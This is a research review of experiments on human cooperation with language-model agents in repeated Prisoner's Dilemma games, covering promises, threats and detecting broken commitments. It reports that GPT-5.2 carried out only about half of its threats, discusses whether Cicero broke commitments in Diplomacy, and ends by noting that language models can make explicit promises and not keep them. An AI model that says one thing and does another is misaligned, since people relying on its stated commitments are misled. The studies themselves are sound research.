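| Partner and chat | Participants | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 72 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 89% | 85% |
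| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 76% |

The first round gives the clearest evidence about the messages, because the players have not yet seen each other act in that game. GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 89% of first rounds whether or not it could chat, but people without chat defected in 42% of first rounds, nearly always against a partner that cooperated. Experience partly made up for the lack of messages. In games without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

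People who chatted with the AI acted as if they believed it, but Anwar and Georgalos did not ask them what they expected it to do. Participants might also have cooperated to keep their own promises. Paying them to predict the AI's choice accurately before each round could help separate these explanations.

People who trusted GPT-5.2 were usually right to. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 82% of cases with one chat per game and in 95% with a chat every round. The experiment therefore shows that people can come to rely on a mostly reliable agent, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice an unreliable one.

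#### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. Their figures combine people's statements with the AI's. In chats before every round, people made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats, so the 50% figure must mostly reflect GPT-5.2's behavior.

The same is true of promises to cooperate if the partner did. Players kept these promises 94% of the time after a single chat and 98% of the time when they chatted before every round, and most of these promises also came from GPT-5.2. A person who took everything the AI wrote literally would have predicted its cooperation well but its punishments badly. The experiment does not show whether people noticed this.

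#### Does talking remove the bias against machines?

When people chatted before every round, they cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person (*p* = 0.051). In the last three games, the gap was 3.0 points and far from significant. The bias that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found did not appear.

This does not establish that conversation removed the bias, because no pairs of people played without chat and the experiment therefore can't show whether there was a bias to remove. GPT-5.2 also opened with cooperation far more reliably than S++ does, which could make people more cooperative whatever it wrote.

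The conditions differed in other ways. The groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, while the silent group and the human pairs played in Birmingham. People had 120 seconds for each chat with the AI but 40 seconds with another person. Anwar and Georgalos expected the change of laboratory to make no difference. The change is unlikely to explain the 35-point gain from chat, but it could contribute to an eight-point gap.

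*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) also reports that agents based on language models can overcome people's tendency to cooperate less with machines. But in interviews for *When Trust Collides* (2025), people who had played against partners they took to be a person, a rule-based AI or a language model said they had been more cautious with the language model. Some thought it could recognize their habits and adapt its strategy, so an agent that seems perceptive may also seem more dangerous.

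Of the studies Anwar and Georgalos cite, a 2023 study by Bogliacino and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on whether people believe AI-generated promises. The AI made promises more often than people did, but listeners believed each one less, so overall trust was similar.

### Telling true promises from false ones

People's suspicions are a poor guide to who is lying. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy games, human players suspected the AI agent Cicero more than they suspected each other, although Cicero appeared to break fewer commitments than they did.

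*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse problem of whether language models can predict if people will keep their word. Its method shows how to test people's understanding of agents. Forty-two students in China played a total of 1,260 rounds of a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, chatting with GPT-4o agents before each round. The agents had five different personalities. Eight other language models then predicted the students' choices from the records.

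In the rounds used for prediction, the students promised to cooperate in 96% of their announcements and broke 27.6% of these promises. The table shows how often the models predicted correctly in the 646 rounds with an announcement. The last row shows how often a reader who believed every announcement would have been right.

| Basis for the prediction | All announcements | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
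| Both players' earlier actions in the game | 73% | 76% | 65% |
| The same, plus the current conversation | 74% | 95% | 17% |
| Belief in every announcement | 73% | 100% | 0% |

Reading the conversation hardly changed the models' overall accuracy, but it made them much more gullible. A study that reported only overall accuracy could not distinguish a careful reader from someone who believes everything. Any test of whether people can detect an agent's lies therefore needs to report accuracy separately for kept and broken promises.

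The models overestimated follow-through most when a student announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. Given only the earlier actions, the models estimated a 13% chance that the student would follow through. Given the conversation as well, they estimated 69%, but the students followed through 40% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues added a list of what the student had said and then done in each earlier round, the estimate fell to 40%, matching the actual rate. A similar list of an agent's promises and actions might help people judge whether it will keep its next promise, though the study did not test this.

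People make a similar mistake with one another's promises. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Houser in which observers read other people's written messages. The observers could tell promises from empty talk, but they overestimated how often the writers kept their promises and could not reliably tell which promises the writers would break.

Students were also more honest with some agents than with others, keeping 82% of their announcements to the agreeable agent and 68% of those to the extraverted one. How often the agents cooperated does not fully explain how students treated them. The neurotic agent cooperated least of the five, yet students cooperated with it 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the extraverted agent, though this difference was not significant. The personality prompts changed both what the agents did and how they talked, so the study can't isolate the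 effect of their words.

### Fixed sentences and free text

S#'s fixed list of sentences lets it state a plan exactly in simple games but limits what it can explain. For example, "Listen or be punished" leaves out how long the punishment will last.

A language model can describe a whole strategy. Under Anwar and Georgalos's coding rules, "if you play B, I'll switch to B next round" (B means defecting) describes tit-for-tat. Adding "and stay there" makes the threat permanent. Their published counts imply that 98% of GPT-5.2's statements before a game contained a rule of this kind, compared with 21% of people's. In chats before every round, the shares were about 80% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for people. When people chatted with one another, their messages had a median length of two words and almost never contained a rule.

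Free text also makes it easier to leave out part of a plan. In the chats before each game, about 18% of all statements set a condition for future rounds but gave too little detail to identify a strategy. Even careful readers disagreed about such statements. The two authors each classified the same sample of statements by strategy, using coding rules they had written themselves. In the half of the sample reserved for the final check, they agreed 77% of the time, or 0.60 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants had no coding rules and at most three minutes to chat.

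Announcements about the current round are much easier to interpret. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two researchers read the students' conversations and judged whether each student had announced cooperation, defection or neither. They scored 0.97 on the same scale. The task was simpler and the conversations were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the two scores suggest that free text can be clear about the next move and vague about the long-term plan.

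People who can write freely can also avoid committing to an action. In about 36% of the rounds used for prediction, the students did not say what they would do, often because they did not chat at all.

Vague wording can be a sign that a speaker is less likely to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Turmunkh and colleagues of a high-stakes television game show, in which contestants who made conditional or implicit statements cooperated less than those who made explicit, unconditional promises. A speaker limited to a list of definite sentences can't reveal doubts in this way. It is unclear whether this cue works for language models, which can write an explicit promise and then not keep it.
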